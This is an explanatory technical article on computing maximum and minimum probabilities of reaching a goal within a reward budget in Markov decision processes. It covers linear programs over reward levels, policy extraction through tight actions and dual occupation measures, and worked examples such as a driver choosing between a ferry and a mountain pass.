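# Maximising the probability of reaching a goal under a reward threshold in Markov decision processes: linear programming over reward levels

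## Markov decision processes, goals and reward thresholds

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. At each step, a planner sees the current state and chooses an action. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. Many planning problems involve reaching a goal with a limited resource. For example, a robot has to reach its charging station before its battery runs out. The planner wants a rule for choosing actions that maximises the probability of reaching the goal within the budget. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the maximum probability and a rule that achieves it, provided that the model records how much of the budget remains.

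### The model

A driver in a village wants to get to the town across the lake, which has the nearest petrol station. Trying the ferry uses 2 litres of fuel, whether or not it is running. With probability 0.5 it is running and the driver reaches the town; otherwise the driver returns to the village. The odds are the same on every attempt. The mountain pass uses 3 litres. The car gets through with probability 0.8 and breaks down for good with probability 0.2. The driver can also wait in the village, which uses no fuel and changes nothing.

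An MDP has finite sets of states and actions, with at least one action available in each state. For a state s and an available action a, P(s, a, t) is the probability that the next state is t, and these probabilities add up to 1 over all t. The journey has three states (village, town, broken down), and the village has three actions. A run is a sequence of states and actions, s₀ a₀ s₁ a₁ s₂ and so on, in which every step has positive probability.

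A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability distribution over actions, from the history of the run so far. The verification literature also calls it a scheduler, strategy or adversary. A deterministic policy never randomises. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, so a memoryless driver does the same thing in the village every time, whatever the fuel gauge shows. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines how the run unfolds, and every event of interest has a definite probability.

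Each action a in a state s also carries a reward, a non-negative integer rew(s, a). The accumulated reward of a finite run is the sum of the rewards along it:

rew(s₀, a₀) + rew(s₁, a₁) + … + rew(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)

Reward is called "cost" when less of it is better, as with fuel. *Energy-Utility Quantiles* (Baier, Daum and colleagues, 2015) uses this convention. Other work attaches the reward to the state and counts it when the run leaves that state, which changes little besides the bookkeeping. Fractional amounts can be made whole by using a smaller unit, such as decilitres instead of litres.

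### The threshold problem

Fix a start state, a set G of goal states and a reward threshold r. The main problem is to find

the maximum, over all policies, of the probability that a run reaches G with accumulated reward at most r,

together with a policy that attains it. Such a policy always exists, as Ummels and Baier (2013), in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models*, point out, so the word "maximum" is justified. A run that arrives one unit over budget counts as a failure, exactly like a run that never arrives. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, build this into the definition by giving every run that misses the target an infinite total.

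Suppose the driver has 5 litres. Taking the pass at once succeeds with probability 0.8. Trying the ferry every time allows two attempts and succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The best plan is to try the ferry once and, if it is not running, take the pass with the remaining 3 litres, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. This plan chooses an action based on the fuel left as well as the place. A memoryless policy uses only the place and achieves at most about 0.82, even if the driver chooses by tossing a coin with the best possible bias in the village.

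If a controller makes the choices, the maximum probability is the best that any controller can achieve. But in verification, the choices often represent an unknown environment or details that the model leaves unspecified, as Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*. If G is then a set of bad states, the maximum is an upper bound on the risk, however the environment behaves.

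Three variants come up constantly:

- The accumulated reward must be at least r when the run reaches the goal, as when a machine has to finish with a minimum amount of useful work done.
- The threshold is unknown, and the planner wants the smallest budget that gives a required probability of success.
- The policy must also keep some expected cost below a limit; Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, give the example of maximising the probability of successful message transmission while expected energy use stays below 100 millijoules.

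### Why minimising expected cost does not solve it

The classical way to plan with costs is to minimise the expected total cost of reaching the goal. This is the stochastic shortest path problem, and polynomial-time methods for it have existed for decades. However, a plan with a low expected cost can still often exceed a budget, so minimising expected cost may not maximise the probability of reaching the goal within that budget.

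Suppose two policies both reach the goal with certainty. The first always costs 5, while the second costs 0 with probability 0.9 and 50 with probability 0.1. Their expected costs are equal, since 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 50 = 5. With a budget of 5, the first policy stays within budget with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.9. With a budget of 4, the first policy always exceeds it, while the second still stays within it with probability 0.9. Which policy is more likely to stay within budget therefore depends on the budget, and the expected cost alone cannot determine it.

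The driver has the same problem. Among the plans certain to arrive if fuel were unlimited, trying the ferry until it runs has the least expected fuel use. It takes two attempts on average, hence 4 litres, but with 5 litres in the tank it fails in a quarter of the runs. Randour and colleagues give a similar example about a commute. Going by car has the best expected time, 33 minutes, but heavy traffic stretches the trip to 71 minutes with probability 0.1. The train arrives within 40 minutes with probability 0.99, and cycling always takes 45 minutes. Someone who must arrive within 40 minutes should therefore take the train rather than the car.

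A second difficulty with expected cost is that it is infinite if a run can get stuck before reaching the goal and accumulate cost forever, so the usual formulation assumes that the goal is reachable with probability 1. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes two solutions. Both maximise the probability of reaching the goal first and minimise cost second, but one ignores the cost of failed runs, while the other counts it until the goal becomes unreachable. The threshold problem does not have this difficulty, because a run that gets stuck counts as a failure.

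Its own weakness is that it treats all failures alike. Two policies that overspend equally often score the same, even if one overspends by 1 and the other by 1,000. A high probability of success is also not a worst-case guarantee. In the commuting example, the train can in principle be late repeatedly, so relying on it alone cannot satisfy an employer who insists that the commuter always arrive within 60 minutes. Randour and colleagues find that the commuter can meet this requirement by trying the train and switching to cycling after three consecutive delays. This plan takes at most 58 minutes and about 37 on average.

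### Where the problem comes from

Several fields arrived at this problem separately. Operations researchers have long been dissatisfied with expected reward as an objective. *Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017) traces risk-sensitive MDPs back to Howard and Matheson, who replaced expected reward with an exponential utility function in 1972. Researchers in AI planning encountered the problem when studying dead ends, which are states from which no plan can succeed and which make expected cost unusable without modification.

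The formulation with reward levels comes mainly from probabilistic model checking, the automatic verification of systems with random behaviour. Tools in this field had long computed the probability of reaching a state within a reward bound by going through the bounds one after another. Ummels and Baier rewrote that computation as a linear program because colleagues who worked on operating systems wanted to know, for instance, how much energy a system needs at the start to complete all its tasks with a probability above 0.98. In *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, Haase and Kiefer (2014) studied how hard such questions are in general. In one of their examples, the investigators on a research project can hire a programmer, travel or buy equipment. Each choice costs money and has an uncertain result, and the question is whether some strategy keeps the project on budget with probability at least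 0.85.

### The linear program without a threshold

A linear program is the problem of finding values of several real variables that minimise or maximise a weighted sum of them, subject to finitely many linear equations and inequalities. Products and powers of variables are not allowed. Algorithms that solve linear programs exactly in polynomial time have existed for decades, and in 2026 OpenAI settled a famous open question by finding a strongly polynomial one, as Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* "Strongly polynomial" means that the number of arithmetic operations depends on the number of variables and constraints, not on the size of the numbers in them.

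Leave the budget aside for a moment and ask only for the maximum probability of ever reaching G. The standard linear program has one non-negative variable x(s) for each state s:

minimise the sum of all x(s), subject to

- x(s) = 1 for every s in G;
- x(s) = 0 for every s from which no run reaches G;
- x(s) ≥ Σₜ P(s, a, t) · x(t) for every other state s and every action a available in it.

The third line requires each state's variable to be at least the average of its successors' variables for every action. In the solution, x(s) is the maximum probability of reaching the goal from s.

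Minimising the sum of the values x(s) gives the maximum probabilities of reaching the goal. If the values satisfy the constraints, then under any policy x(s) is at least the average value one step later, and by repetition at least the average value n steps later. In that average, runs that have reached the goal contribute 1 each and the others contribute at least 0, so x(s) is at least the probability of reaching the goal within n steps. This holds for every n and every policy, so x(s) is at least the maximum probability. The maximum probabilities themselves satisfy the constraints, so they are the smallest values that do, and they minimise the sum.

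An example from the tutorial by Forejt and colleagues shows the program at work. A system starts up and then attempts a task in one of two ways. The safe procedure succeeds with probability 0.3, fails for good with probability 0.1 and sends the system back to the start with probability 0.6. The risky one succeeds or fails with probability 0.5 each. Write x for the start state and y for the state in which the system chooses a procedure. The constraints are

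x ≥ y,  y ≥ 0.6x + 0.3,  y ≥ 0.5.

The smallest solution is x = y = 0.75. The safe procedure reaches this value because three of every four runs that end are successful. The risky procedure reaches only 0.5.

For large models, practical tools usually use value iteration instead of solving this linear program. Value iteration starts from 0 and recomputes each state's value from its successors' values until they barely change. Forejt and colleagues run it on the same example and stop when no value changes by more than 0.001. After 23 rounds, the start state's value is 0.74849, an error of 0.00151, which is larger than the tolerance. Linear programming gives exactly 0.75, but according to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), it is often slower than other methods on models with more than a few thousand states.

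A memoryless deterministic policy can always maximise the probability of eventually reaching the goal, so using history or randomisation cannot raise it further. For example, a driver with unlimited fuel would keep trying the ferry until it runs, and would arrive with probability 1.

### End components and zero-reward cycles

An end component is a set of states and actions within which a policy can keep the run forever, visiting all of the states again and again. In the journey, the village and the action of waiting form an end component. End components are why the program must minimise and cannot just solve equations. Suppose the ferry has closed for the season, so the driver can only take the pass or wait. The best probability v of reaching the town then satisfies v = max(0.8, v), but so does every number from 0.8 to 1. Only the smallest solution, 0.8, is a probability that some policy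 attains. Reading a policy from the solution also takes some care, because waiting preserves the value v and so appears as good as taking the pass, although a driver who always waits never arrives.

Waiting is also a zero-reward cycle, a loop of actions that collects no reward. Such cycles matter once the problem includes the fuel budget again, because a finite tank limits the number of trips in a run but not the number of waits. The driver's best plan with 5 litres is not memoryless on the three states of the journey, because in the village the plan is to take the ferry with 5 litres left and the pass with 3. It becomes memoryless if "village with 5 litres" and "village with 3 litres" count as two different states, and the linear program for reachability then also applies to the budgeted problem.

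## The linear program over states and reward levels

The unfolding of an MDP for a reward threshold r contains r + 1 copies of every state s, written (s, 0), (s, 1), …, (s, r). The second component is the reward level, which is the reward that the run may still collect. A run starts in (s₀, r). If it takes action a in (s, i) and moves to state t, it continues in (t, i − rew(s, a)), provided that rew(s, a) ≤ i. If rew(s, a) > i, the run exceeds the threshold and counts as a failure from then on, because rewards are never negative and the run cannot get back under the threshold.

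With 5 litres of fuel, the driver starts in (village, 5). Trying the ferry leads to (town, 3) or (village, 3), each with probability 0.5. Taking the pass from (village, 3) leads to (town, 0) with probability 0.8 and to (broken down, 0) with probability 0.2.

In the original model, the state "town" does not show whether the driver arrived within budget, because that depends on the whole journey. In the unfolding, a run that has overspent never reaches a copy of the town, so reaching any copy is a success. The problem is now ordinary reachability, in which the planner maximises the probability of reaching any pair (g, i) with g in G.

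Every run of the original model that stays within budget corresponds to one run of the unfolding with the same probability, because the starting budget and the actions determine all the levels. The level can therefore be computed from the history of states and actions, so a history-dependent policy can use it even in the original model, where it is not part of the state. The two models thus offer the same choices and have the same maximum probability of reaching the goal within budget.

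Many tools count upwards instead. Hahn and Hartmanns (2016), in *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe the traditional method, which adds a variable to the model that starts at 0 and grows with every reward. Reaching a goal state counts only if this variable is within the bound. Haase and Kiefer also pair each state with the cost spent so far. There are infinitely many such pairs, but a finite part is enough because costs above the budget B need no tracking. In the convention used here, a run that has spent c is at level B − c. Counting down makes each level the remaining budget, so a solution for budget r also contains the answer for every smaller budget. For a minimum threshold, the level would be the reward still needed.

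### The program

The program has one variable x(s, i) for each pair. In the solution, x(s, i) is the maximum probability of reaching the goal from s while spending at most i. Ummels and Baier wrote the program for rewards on states, and Baier and colleagues adapted it to rewards on pairs of a state and an action:

minimise the sum of all x(s, i), for every state s and every i from 0 to r, subject to

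- x(s, i) = 1 for every s in G;
- x(s, i) = 0 for every s from which no run reaches G;
- x(s, i) ≥ 0 for all other pairs;
- x(s, i) ≥ Σₜ P(s, a, t) · x(t, i − rew(s, a)) for every other state s and every action a available in it with rew(s, a) ≤ i.

The first line applies at every level, including 0, because arriving with an empty tank still counts. The second line covers states that cannot reach the goal on any budget, such as "broken down". Minimisation would set these variables to 0 anyway, but finding the states first, with a quick search backwards from the goal, makes the program smaller. Both papers also allow a set of forbidden states that the run must not enter before reaching the goal. For these states, the program sets x to 0 at every level and drops the constraints of the last line.

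The last line compares the actions whose reward is at most i. Each action gives an average over the possible next states, with each next state taken at the level that remains after the action. Actions whose reward exceeds i add no constraint, so they cannot raise the value.

The program must state that the variables are non-negative because the last line does not always bound them from below. If every action in s uses more than i, that line does not restrict x(s, i) at all. In the village with 1 litre left, the driver does not have enough fuel for the ferry or the pass. Waiting uses no fuel, but its constraint is x(village, 1) ≥ x(village, 1), which every number satisfies. Without the non-negativity constraint in the third line, x(village, 1) could be arbitrarily low, and the sum would have no minimum. Ummels and Baier include this constraint. The version in Baier and colleagues omits it,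 so anyone who copies that version has to add it.

For a budget of 5 litres, the driver's program has 3 × 6 = 18 variables. The town's six equal 1 and the broken-down car's six equal 0. Write vᵢ for x(village, i). Apart from waiting, the constraints on the remaining six are

vᵢ ≥ 0 for every i,  vᵢ ≥ 0.5 + 0.5 · vᵢ₋₂ for i ≥ 2 (the ferry),  vᵢ ≥ 0.8 for i ≥ 3 (the pass).

The smallest solution is v₀ = v₁ = 0, v₂ = 0.5, v₃ = v₄ = 0.8 and v₅ = 0.9. The last value is the probability of reaching the goal by trying the ferry once and then taking the pass. A fourth litre does not help a driver who has three, but a fifth raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.9.

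### Why the smallest solution is the maximum probability

The maximum probability at (s, i) is the largest of several averages, one for each action that keeps the total reward within the threshold. A linear program cannot take a maximum directly, but it can require x(s, i) to be at least as large as each average. The smallest value that meets these constraints is the largest average, so the program minimises the sum of the variables. Maximising the sum would not work, because the constraints set no upper limit on the variables that the first two lines leave open. Setting all of these to 1,000, for example, satisfies every constraint.

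The variables depend on one another, so lowering one might conceivably force another up. It never does. Suppose that x and y both satisfy the constraints, and let z(s, i) be the smaller of x(s, i) and y(s, i) for each pair. If x(s, i) is the smaller one, then for every affordable action

z(s, i) = x(s, i) ≥ Σₜ P(s, a, t) · x(t, i − rew(s, a)) ≥ Σₜ P(s, a, t) · z(t, i − rew(s, a)).

The same holds with y in place of x, so z satisfies the constraints too. One solution is therefore smallest in every variable, and minimising the sum finds it. Any positive weights in the sum give the same solution. Minimising only x(s₀, r) would still give the right probability for the start, but other variables could be too large.

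Ummels and Baier state without proof that this smallest solution consists of the maximum probabilities. The unfolding is itself an MDP, so the argument for ordinary reachability applies. The only new case is a policy that takes an action whose reward exceeds i. The run then fails and contributes 0 from then on, and the non-negativity constraint ensures that x(s, i) is at least 0.

Any values that satisfy the constraints are upper bounds on the maximum probabilities, even if they are not the smallest solution. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, use the same fact about ordinary reachability to make results checkable. Verification tools can contain bugs, round badly or rely on a faulty commercial solver, but a list of values between 0 and 1 that satisfies the inequalities proves the upper bound however it was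 computed. Anyone can check the list by substituting the values into the inequalities. Chatterjee and colleagues proved this in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and generated a verified checker from the proof. The checker uses exact fractions because rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic often break the inequalities slightly.

This also works for budgets. If G is a set of bad states, a safety argument needs an upper bound, and a solver that stops before reaching the minimum still provides one if its values satisfy the constraints. Lower bounds on the maximum are harder to certify because values above the maximum can also satisfy the equations, as with the closed ferry. A certificate for a lower bound must therefore also show that the run makes progress towards the goal.

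### The size of the program and the choice of units

The program has r + 1 variables for each state and at most r + 1 constraints for each action in a state. Ummels and Baier give its size as r times the size of the model, which includes the digits of its rewards and probabilities. A model with 1,000 states, five actions in each and a budget of r = 10,000 leads to about 10 million variables and 50 million constraints. One more decimal digit in the budget makes the program ten times as large. The running time is polynomial in r and the size of the model, so it is pseudo-polynomial.

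This is an upper limit, since a run from a given start often cannot reach every pair. The driver who sets out with 5 litres can be in the village with 5, 3 or 1 litres, but never with 4 or 2. Leaving out the unreachable pairs shrinks the program but loses the answers for the other budgets. The constraints at level i involve only levels up to i, so a solver can solve the levels in order instead of all at once.

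Ummels and Baier turn fractional rewards into integers by multiplying them all by K, the least common multiple of their denominators. Hahn and Hartmanns point out that the threshold must also be multiplied by K. For example, if the ferry used 1.5 litres and the pass 2.25, K would be 4, the rewards would become 6 and 9, and a budget of 5 litres would become 20, so the program would have 21 levels instead of 6. If the scaled threshold is not an integer, the planner can round it down, because sums of integer rewards are always integers.

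Dividing the rewards and the budget by a common divisor of the rewards makes the program smaller. If the model gives the fuel use as 20 and 30 decilitres and the budget as 55, dividing by 10 turns the rewards into 2 and 3 and the budget into 5.5, which rounds down to 5. The program shrinks from 56 levels to 6 and loses no accuracy, because every trip uses a multiple of 10 decilitres and so cannot use the last 5. Rounding the rewards themselves changes the problem. If the planner rounds every reward up and the budget down, any plan that stays within the rounded budget also stays within the real one, so the computed maximum probability is at most the true one.

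### Random costs: a worked example

So far, the cost of an action has been known in advance. Often it is random as well. In one of Haase and Kiefer's examples, a trip from Copenhagen to Kyoto through Singapore takes an hour longer with probability 0.1 because of congestion. They therefore attach costs to transitions. Write P(s, a, t, k) for the probability that action a in state s leads to t at cost k. The level now falls by a different amount for each outcome, so the subtraction depends on the term of the sum:

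x(s, i) ≥ Σ P(s, a, t, k) · x(t, i − k), where the sum runs over all t and all k ≤ i.

Outcomes with a reward greater than i contribute nothing, but an action with such outcomes remains available because its other outcomes may still succeed.

Haase and Kiefer give a small model in which this matters. A run starts in q₀, where the only action leads to q₁ and costs 1 or 3, each with probability 1/2. In q₁, two actions lead to the goal. Action a₁ always costs 3, and action a₂ costs 6 or 1, each with probability 1/2. The budget is 5.

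In q₁ at level 0, the reward of every outcome of either action exceeds the level, so x(q₁, 0) = 0. At levels 1 and 2, the reward of a₁ is still too high, but a₂ succeeds if its reward is 1, which has probability 1/2. From level 3 on, a₁ succeeds with certainty.

The constraint for q₀ is

x(q₀, i) ≥ 1/2 · x(q₁, i − 1) + 1/2 · x(q₁, i − 3),

without the terms whose level would be negative. At level 4, for instance, the right-hand side is 1/2 · x(q₁, 3) + 1/2 · x(q₁, 1) = 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4. At level 2, only the first term remains, and it equals 1/2 · x(q₁, 1) = 1/4. The following table shows all the values up to level 6, together with the probability that each action achieves in q₁.

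| Level i | a₁ in q₁ | a₂ in q₁ | x(q₁, i) | x(q₀, i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a budget of 5, the maximum probability is x(q₀, 5) = 3/4. If the first step costs 1, the run reaches q₁ at level 4, where a₁ is better. If it costs 3, the run reaches q₁ at level 2, where only a₂ can succeed. A policy that ignores the level succeeds with probability only 1/2. Always taking a₁ gives a total cost of 4 or 6 with equal probability, and always taking a₂ gives 2, 4, 7 or 9 with equal probability, so half the runs stay within the budget in either case. Choosing between the actions at random averages these results and also gives 1/2. Minimising expected cost gives 1/2 too, because it always selects a₁, which costs 3, while a₂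 costs 3.5 on average.

The example has no cycles, so the table can be worked through without an LP solver. Larger models with random costs fit the earlier form of the program after a small change. Let a₂ cost nothing and lead to one of two new states, each with probability 1/2. Each new state has a single action, which leads to the goal and costs 6 in one state and 1 in the other. At level 5, the cost of 6 exceeds the level, so the last line of the program does not constrain that state's variable. The variable is 0 only because variables must be non-negative.

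### The minimum probability

If the environment makes the choices and the goal is desirable, the planner may want to know what probability of success is guaranteed whatever the environment chooses. This is the minimum probability over all policies. Ummels and Baier give the example of several processes that compete for access to a shared resource. The reward counts the time that one process spends waiting, and the designer wants that process to gain access within r time units with probability above 0.9, in whatever order the others get their turns. The minimum also matters to a planner who controls the choices but wants to avoid G, because it is the lowest risk that any policy can achieve.

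Ummels and Baier obtain the minimum from a mirrored program. With rewards on actions, and with variables between 0 and 1, it reads:

maximise the sum of all x(s, i), subject to

- x(s, i) = 1 for every s in G;
- x(s, i) = 0 for every other pair from which some policy is certain not to reach G within budget i;
- x(s, i) ≤ Σₜ P(s, a, t) · x(t, i − rew(s, a)) for every remaining pair and every action a available in s.

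An adversary picks the action with the smallest average. The smallest of several numbers is the largest number that does not exceed any of them, so the inequalities are reversed and the program maximises the variables.

The two programs also differ in how they treat actions whose reward exceeds i. The program for the maximum leaves them out. Here, one such action makes the minimum 0, because an adversary can take it and exceed the threshold at once. The second line already covers pairs with such an action, so in the remaining pairs every action has reward at most i.

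The second line does more than save work. Suppose again that the ferry has closed and the driver, with 5 litres, can only take the pass or wait. An adversary who always waits keeps the driver in the village forever, so the minimum probability of arriving is 0. Without the second line, the constraints on v = x(village, 5) would be

v ≤ 0.8 (the pass),  v ≤ v (waiting).

The second inequality is always true, so maximisation gives v = 0.8. This value wrongly implies that the driver arrives with probability at least 0.8 under every policy. The driver can wait forever without exceeding the budget, because waiting is a zero-reward cycle, and the inequality for waiting does not account for the lack of progress. Setting v to 0 beforehand removes the error. The program for the maximum does not have this problem, since minimisation keeps x from rising above what some policy achieves.

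Once the second line has fixed these zeros, the minimum probabilities are the largest solution of the program. From every remaining pair, each policy has a positive probability of reaching the goal within budget. Because the unfolding is finite, a run eventually leaves these pairs with probability 1. Suppose the adversary follows a policy that attains the minimum. By the third line, x(s, i) is at most the average value of x after one step, after two steps and so on. In the limit, runs that have reached the goal contribute 1 to this average, runs that have reached a pair with value 0 contribute 0, and the share of all other runs tends to 0. So x(s, i) is at most the minimum probability, and the minimum probabilities themselves satisfy the constraints.

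Chatterjee and colleagues state that, for ordinary reachability, the equations for the minimum have exactly one solution once the zero values are fixed, unlike the equations for the maximum.

Both the state and the level determine whether a pair belongs in the second line, but these pairs can be found without searching the whole unfolding. Ummels and Baier compute, for each state, the smallest budget at which every policy has a positive probability of success. All levels below it get the value 0. Their algorithm resembles Dijkstra's method for shortest paths and settles the states in order of increasing budget. Its only arithmetic is addition, and for this task its running time is at most proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions, however large r is. A state where a policy can stay forever without accumulating reward, such as the village with its option to wait,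 never gets a finite budget, so its variables are 0 at every level.

In the example with q₀ and q₁, the smallest such budget for q₁ is 3, because the adversary can choose a₁, which never succeeds with less, whereas a₂ can succeed with 1. For q₀ it is 4, because the first step uses at least 1. So x(q₁, i) is 0 up to level 2 and x(q₀, i) is 0 up to level 3. From level 3 to level 5, the adversary's best choice in q₁ is a₂, which succeeds with probability 1/2, and from level 6 on both actions always succeed. Therefore x(q₀, 5) = 1/2 · x(q₁, 4) + 1/2 · x(q₁, 2) = 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 0 = 1/4. With a budget of 5, the probability of success lies between 1/4 and 3/4, however the actions are chosen. Guaranteeing a probability of 1 requires a budget of 9, because the first step can use 3 and the second can use 6.

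## Extracting a policy from the solution

The linear program's solution gives a probability for each pair of a state and a reward level, but a controller needs an action for each pair. A planner can find these actions by comparing the two sides of each constraint, or by solving a second linear program whose variables represent how often the policy takes each action.

### Tight actions

An action a with rew(s, a) ≤ i is tight at (s, i) if its constraint holds with equality:

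x(s, i) = Σₜ P(s, a, t) · x(t, i − rew(s, a)).

A tight action preserves the maximum probability on average. Any other action lowers the average, and no later choice can make up for the loss. With 5 litres, the ferry is tight because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 = v₅, while the pass gives only 0.8. With 3 litres, the pass is tight, while the ferry gives only 0.5. These two choices make up the driver's best plan.

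An optimal policy takes only tight actions, as Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) prove in *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*. If a policy took a non-tight action after a history that occurs with positive probability, following an optimal continuation from the end of that history instead would raise the overall probability of success, so the policy would not be optimal. Their proof is for ordinary reachability, so it also applies to the unfolding.

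Every pair with a positive value outside the goal has at least one tight action. Otherwise the solver could lower x(s, i) slightly without violating any constraint, and the sum would fall. This argument requires x(s, i) to have a positive weight in the sum. Suppose the driver has 4 litres and the program minimises only v₄. The pass requires v₄ ≥ 0.8, and the ferry requires v₄ ≥ 0.5 + 0.5 · v₂. The true value of v₂ is 0.5, but any value up to 0.6 also allows v₄ = 0.8. If the solver returns v₂ = 0.6, the ferry looks tight with 4 litres, although a driver who takes it arrives with probability at most 0.75. Giving every pair a positive weight prevents this.

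The usual linear program for discounted rewards, which count for less the later they arrive, needs the same care. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) weights each state by the probability that a run starts there. If that probability is 0 for some state and the best policies never visit it, the state's value can be too high and its tight actions can be misleading.

### The zero-reward trap

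A policy that chooses a tight action at every pair can still be useless. Suppose state s has two actions, "Stay" and "Go". Stay has reward 0 and returns to s. Go has reward 1 and leads to the goal with probability 1/2 and to a dead end otherwise. Then x(s, 0) = 0, and x(s, i) = 1/2 for every i ≥ 1. Both actions are tight at (s, i) when i ≥ 1, but a policy that always chooses Stay never reaches the goal.

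The constraint for "stay" is x(s, i) ≥ x(s, i), so "stay" is tight at every level. A policy that always stays therefore uses only tight actions but never reaches the goal. The same is true of the driver who waits in the village.

The remedy is to choose among the tight actions by working backwards from the goal:

1. Mark all goal pairs (g, i).
2. Find an unmarked pair with a positive value and a tight action that can lead to a marked pair in one step. Choose this action for the pair and mark the pair.
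3. Repeat the second step until every pair with a positive value is marked.

In the example, "go" can lead to the goal, so the procedure chooses it at every level from 1 up. It cannot choose "stay", which only leads back to the same pair.

The procedure can always mark another pair until none are left. If it could not, the tight actions of the unmarked pairs would lead only to other unmarked pairs or to pairs with value 0. An optimal policy uses only tight actions, so it could never reach the goal from an unmarked pair. The pair's value would then be 0, but the procedure covers only pairs with positive values.

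The chosen policy also attains the maximum. From each marked pair, it has a positive probability of moving to a pair that was marked earlier, and so of eventually reaching the goal. Because there are finitely many pairs, the run reaches the goal or a pair with value 0 with probability 1. The value ends at 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and its expected value stays the same at every step, so the probability of success from (s, i) is x(s, i).

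Chatterjee and colleagues turn this idea into a certificate that anyone can check. They give each state a rank. Goal states have rank 0, and every other state's rank is at least one more than the smallest rank that a value-preserving action can reach in one step. If every state with a positive value has a finite rank, the values are lower bounds on the maximum probabilities. The certificate does not need to list the policy, because the values and ranks determine suitable actions.

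Loops with a positive reward do not need this treatment, because each pass lowers the level and a run can repeat the loop only finitely often. If "stay" had reward 1, it would still be tight at level 2, where both actions give 1/2. At level 1 it would lead to (s, 0), whose value is 0, so only "go" would be tight. A policy that chose "stay" whenever it was tight would lower the level unnecessarily, but it would choose "go" at level 1 and still succeed with probability 1/2.

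The problem also disappears when the planner wants to avoid G, because a run that loops forever without reaching G counts as a success. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues show that every policy made of tight actions then maximises the probability of avoiding G.

### The dual program

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with one variable for each constraint of the first. If both programs have solutions, their optimal values are equal. The dual here has a variable y(s, i, a) for each pair (s, i) outside the goal and each action a whose reward is at most i. This variable represents the expected number of times that a run takes action a in (s, i). These expected counts form an occupation measure.

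Write P(s, a, G) for the probability that action a leads directly from s into the goal. Let start(s, i) be 1 for the initial pair (s₀, r) and 0 for every other pair. States that cannot reach the goal need no variables. The program is:

maximise the sum of y(s, i, a) · P(s, a, G) over all s, i and a, subject to

- y(s, i, a) ≥ 0 for all s, i and a;
- Σₐ y(s, i, a) ≤ start(s, i) + Σ P(s′, a′, s) · y(s′, i′, a′) for every pair (s, i), where the second sum runs over all s′, i′ and a′ with i′ − rew(s′, a′) = i.

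The second constraint balances the flow out of the pair (left-hand side) against the flow into it (right-hand side). The difference is the flow that stops there, for instance because every useful action would exceed the remaining reward budget. The objective adds up the flow into the goal, and its maximum is the maximum probability of success from (s₀, r).

Dividing each action's flow by the total at the pair gives the policy:

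probability of a in (s, i) = y(s, i, a) / Σ_b y(s, i, b).

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the underlying identity for long-run frequencies: the frequency of a state and an action together is the frequency of the state multiplied by the probability that the policy takes the action there. If the total over all actions is 0 at a pair of state and budget, the policy never visits that pair, so any action will do. The dual can therefore put all its starting weight on a single pair, while the method of tight actions needs a positive weight on every pair. A planner who wants instructions for every possible starting budget can make all the starting weights positive.

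Zero-reward loops do less harm here. In the example with "stay" and "go", the flow through "stay" leaves the pair and immediately returns, so it cancels out of the balance. A solver could return a flow of 9 for "stay" and 1 for "go". The resulting policy chooses "go" with probability 1/10 at each step, so it wastes time but eventually goes, and it succeeds with probability 1/2. However, a planner who replaces the random choice with the most likely action gets "stay" and again loops forever.

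The policy is deterministic if the solution is a vertex, a feasible point that does not lie midway between two other feasible points. The simplex method returns vertices. A vertex has at most as many positive flows as visited pairs, including any flow that stops at a pair. Each visited pair needs at least one positive flow, so it has exactly one. Interior-point methods can return a mixture of actions when several are equally good. Extra constraints, such as a limit on a second cost, allow more positive flows, and an optimal policy may then have to randomise.

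### The example with random costs

In the example of Haase and Kiefer, the first step costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. With a budget of 5, half the flow therefore reaches q₁ at level 4 and the other half at level 2. The objective is

1 · y(q₁, 4, a₁) + 1/2 · y(q₁, 4, a₂) + 1/2 · y(q₁, 2, a₂),

because a₁ always costs 3, while a₂ costs 1 or 6. The flows at level 4 add up to at most 1/2, and so do the flows at level 2. The best solution sends 1/2 through a₁ at level 4 and 1/2 through a₂ at level 2, for a total of 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Dividing by the totals gives probability 1 in both cases, so the policy takes a₁ with 4 left and a₂ with 2 left. The tight actions give the same policy.

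A policy that ignores the level succeeds here with probability 1/2, whether or not it randomises. In other models, randomising partly makes up for ignoring the level. *Taming Infinity one Chunk at a Time* (Ajdarów, Main and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two steps left and two actions. The first action succeeds with probability 1/2 and otherwise allows another try, while the second succeeds with probability 3/4 and otherwise fails for good. Always taking either one gives a success probability of 3/4, and tossing a fair coin at each step to choose between them gives 25/32. A policy that counts the steps can take the first action and then the second, which gives 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 7/8.

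### Running the policy

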